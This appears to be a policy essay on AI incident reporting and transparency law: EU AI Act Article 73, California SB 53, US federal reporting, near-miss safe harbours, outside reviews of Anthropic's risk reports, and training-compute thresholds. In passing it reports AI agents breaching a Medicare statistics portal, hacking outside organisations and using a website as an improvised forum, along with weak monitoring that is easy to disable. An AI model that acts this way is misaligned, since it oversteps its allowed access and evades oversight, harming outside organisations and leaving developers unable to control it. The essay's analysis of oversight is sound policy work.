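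Reporting deadlines are still useful when companies know about an incident but delay reporting it. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised, saying that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. This case is a good argument for short deadlines that allow incomplete first reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) outlines a national security regime that would require reports within 24 hours of discovery, so that a government agency could help contain the damage.

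### Who receives reports and what they publish

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where they occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office will instead receive reports on AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and on AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Patterns should then be easier to see, because one office will hold reports about both the models and many of the products built on them.

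In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General enforces the law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers some support for separating these roles. It studied nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that regulators usually run the compulsory systems, but that companies and workers often trust an agency more if it can't punish them. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that could make its own work look bad.

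From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Because only five to eight companies are covered, officials may have to leave out a great deal to keep a developer anonymous. The first report may also contain very little, because no known breakout has clearly met the threshold. Legislators should not take a low number as evidence of safety, since it could just as easily result from too narrow a definition.

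The AI Act requires no public summary, so outsiders can't always tell whether a company has filed a report. In another 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a blog post from a training company, says OpenAI reported this to the Commission, while Euractiv says OpenAI did not. Euractiv is probably right, since it was questioning the Commission directly, but a public list of filings would have settled the matter.

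### Who investigates

Article 73 leaves the main investigation to the provider, which must assess the risk, correct the problem and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This protects some of the evidence, but the provider still decides most of what gets investigated.

The AI Office can request information about general-purpose models on its own initiative. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office gained its enforcement powers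 on 2 August 2026, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

OpenAI also let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says that such voluntary investigations found concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. The brief recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, and requiring them to plan fixes and share lessons with the rest of the industry. No EU rule requires companies to share those lessons routinely.

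The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate, offers a model. Wei and Heim say that companies are more willing to take part because of this independence and because they gain access to information about the accident. CSET, the Georgetown research group, has proposed a similar independent agency for AI. It would need staff who can read agent logs and the authority to demand those logs, since the AI Office's experience suggests that voluntary disclosure will not always be enough.

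### The federal reporting process

White House statements have gone further than federal law. In October 2026, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The federal agencies published their voluntary practices the next day.

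In early November, Hoefer wrote that officials were still building the system. At the end of the month, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. A federal bill called FRONTIER would combine incident reporting and independent audits with limits on state AI laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Until Congress passes something like it, the task force's demand depends mainly on political pressure.

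The voluntary practices ask companies to keep evidence, notify affected parties and the government, and share information publicly. They also ask companies to define their own severity scores, but the agencies leave a common scale for future work. Without one, officials will find it hard to compare reports from different companies.

### Near misses and safe harbours

GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious harm is rare, so people learn slowly from a system that records only serious harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

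Those figures also help explain why critics fear a flood of trivial reports. At 300 to one, ten harmful events a year would come with 3,000 near misses. AI companies could have far more, because they run huge numbers of agents and their controls may block many forbidden actions every day. The federal definition of a near miss would exclude few of these, since it includes any event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident.

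A regulator could ask for an individual report only when an agent gets past a control that should have stopped it. For blocked attempts, companies could submit quarterly totals along with the number of agent runs. Officials could then calculate incident rates, which the public databases almost never provide. The 2025 national security proposal would instead have developers write down before release why a model is safe, and later report any event that weakened one of those claims.

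A vague threshold creates the opposite problem, because companies can argue their way out of reporting. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The burden of reporting is a weak objection to requiring reports from the handful of large frontier developers, who already have to collect much of the information. Hennis points out that signatories to the Code of Practice have to reassess their safety frameworks when near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable. They therefore already need to track near misses, even though they don't have to report them. The objection is stronger for Article 73, which will cover many small companies that sell high-risk systems.

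Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid report may record what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which Hoefer notes would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies a little, but it doesn't stop a court from using the facts in the report.

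GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Kolt and colleagues also support safe harbours, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The best-known example of a safe harbour is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes names from the reports. The regulator mostly can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

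US rail officials copied the aviation system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's other voluntary schemes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies.

The rail example suggests that legal protection alone will not get companies to report. There are so few frontier developers that if even one or two refused, the reports would have a large gap. It seems better to require developers to report serious near misses but bar regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its own report. Regulators could still act on evidence they obtain elsewhere. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary but can be compulsory, and that researchers agree they should not be punitive.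 There is less reason to offer protection for incidents that do cause harm. One study Wei and Heim cite found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

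## Requiring disclosure of safety practices and computing power

Incident reports cover events in which something went wrong. Routine disclosures cover developers' ordinary practices, such as how they test a model and which safeguards they leave on. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed the practice that The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No law would have required an incident report about those chats unless someone had been harmed.

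### What the public sees and what officials see

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The law lists these topics but sets almost no standard for the company's commitments on each.

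Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller companies, the report contains little more than product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they can report that they used none.

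Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could give officials their earliest warning, because employees can use a model long before its release. But the developer designs the assessment and writes the summary, and SB 53 does not entitle the office to the full assessment.

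The EU gives regulators more information than California does but entitles the public to less. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they built each model, including its training compute, and to provide that documentation to the AI Office on request. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the office their full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as the public needs them to assess or reduce those risks.

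| | Public | Officials only |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; transparency report for each release | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| EU | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed | Full framework and model reports; technical documentation; notice of crossing the compute threshold |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California framework and its public summary for the EU. The AI Office can compare it with the full version, but California has no such routine check. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted originals for five years, but they don't have to send them to the state.

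### How much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. Their latest index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of a released model. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic.

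The companies' average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and a middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. They published plenty of safety and capability test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

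The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates the decline in openness because the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies that were scored in both years, all prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

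The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline for judging the law. The law may not raise scores much, because it doesn't require companies to publish anything about training data or training compute, two of the topics where they scored worst.

### Whether companies follow their own frameworks

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework sets out risk tiers from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI published the framework in May but gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

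OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. It called that policy the foundation of its approach and the newer framework an explanation of how its practices fit the law. The Midas Project replies that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

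The framework's wording gives OpenAI some discretion over its use of tiers. OpenAI promises to use them "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and never expressly promises to publish a tier. But OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments. OpenAI therefore seems to have either skipped the assessment or left out the summary. The allegation is weaker for harmful manipulation, since OpenAI says it is still developing a way to assess that risk.

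The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that its policy called for extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came with the ability to work independently for long periods. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

Both disputes show a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow, because a vague promise is harder to break. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the document as necessary for flexibility. Officials who want to know what a company does should probably read its voluntary policy alongside the legal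 one and ask about the differences.

The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What outside reviewers found

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a detailed public report can leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far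 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

In its public report, Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring misses some use of AI agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It leaves out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator that can store them securely.

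Anthropic withheld more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, describes one difference between the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it expressed more certainty than the company had.

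METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less critical. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

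METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions. In November, METR at least had the right to tell readers whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Any law that requires outside reviews should give reviewers that right, so readers know when they are relying on the reviewer's judgement.

### Adding verification to SB 53

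SB 53 does not require an outside review, which critics see as its main weakness. It also does not let any agency inspect a developer's systems or order tests. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Its new whistleblower protections may be the best check it provides. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

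The Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify*, says that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the job of checking them. For this to work, the report says, California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, and fuller information on serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. It leaves some choices to those implementing the law, including how much detail to demand in safety frameworks. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which may help its ideas reach the right people. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

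California could not require full audits immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's regulatory proposals points out that third-party audits and comparable transparency reports depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The institute expects developing them to take several years. The state could begin by following the EU and requiring companies to send officials their full frameworks and unredacted assessments. This would require secure storage and some technical staff, but no new scientific research.

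### Reporting training compute

Training compute is easier to compare across companies than a safety framework because it is a single number. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to describe their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected model weights. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required reports on the location and computing power of very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

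The EU duty is still in force. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that its model will reach that level. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the notice can arrive before training ends. The company may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it is comparably capable or influential.

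Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate its training compute with a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

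6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of California's. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model of about this size, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula uses the number active per token, not the total.

SB 53 adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material modifications to the original total. If the company in the example used another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, its model would reach California's threshold without getting any larger.

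Because SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their training compute, outsiders often have only estimates. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), the data researcher Hannah Ritchie argues that companies should publish the training compute of every model. They already know the figure and could release it immediately, whereas new systems for reporting security incidents take time to build. Competitors might learn something from the figure, but companies could instead report it confidentially to officials, as they do in the EU.

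### Identifying large customers

Regulators can check the computing power a developer reports against records from the company that supplied it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes adapting the rules that make banks identify their customers. Cloud companies would verify who is renting very large amounts of computing power, keep records and tell the government about customers whose use crosses a threshold.

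Providers could do this without reading a customer's data, because they already know how many chips it rented and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the 3.6 × 10^25 run above would take about 104 days. The provider would have to guess the 40%, but even a rough estimate would expose a developer that understated its compute tenfold.

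The 2023 executive order asked for a narrower version of customer identification, limited to foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed rules in January 2024. Customer identification could miss a developer that split its work among several providers, unless someone combined their records. It would also miss companies that train models in their own data centres, so regulators would still need direct reports or inspections for them.

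### Whether compute still indicates capability

Critics object that training compute is becoming a weaker indicator of what a model can do. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, well below California's threshold.

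Companies can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers and gains much of the larger model's ability with far less training. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate such training data, but SB 53 does not mention it. A model can also do better on hard problems by using more compute while working on them, and that compute is not part of its training total. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well.

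In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reply that compute should serve as a first filter. A regulator can calculate it easily, often before training begins, and use it to decide which models need closer study. Further tests would determine whether those models are dangerous and what safeguards they need.

This is a good answer to complaints that compute thresholds catch harmless models, since a harmless model mostly brings its developer extra paperwork. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to look at them. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but California would have to change its law. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. A similar power would let California officials act sooner.

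OpenAI has suggested measuring capability more directly. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a Next Web article, reports that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Unlike training compute, perplexity would reflect improvements from more efficient methods.

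Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That shift would be a problem for a safety limit based on perplexity, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also can't replace compute as a trigger, because nobody can measure it until there is a model to test. Regulators could still use it as one of several tests for models that cross a compute threshold.
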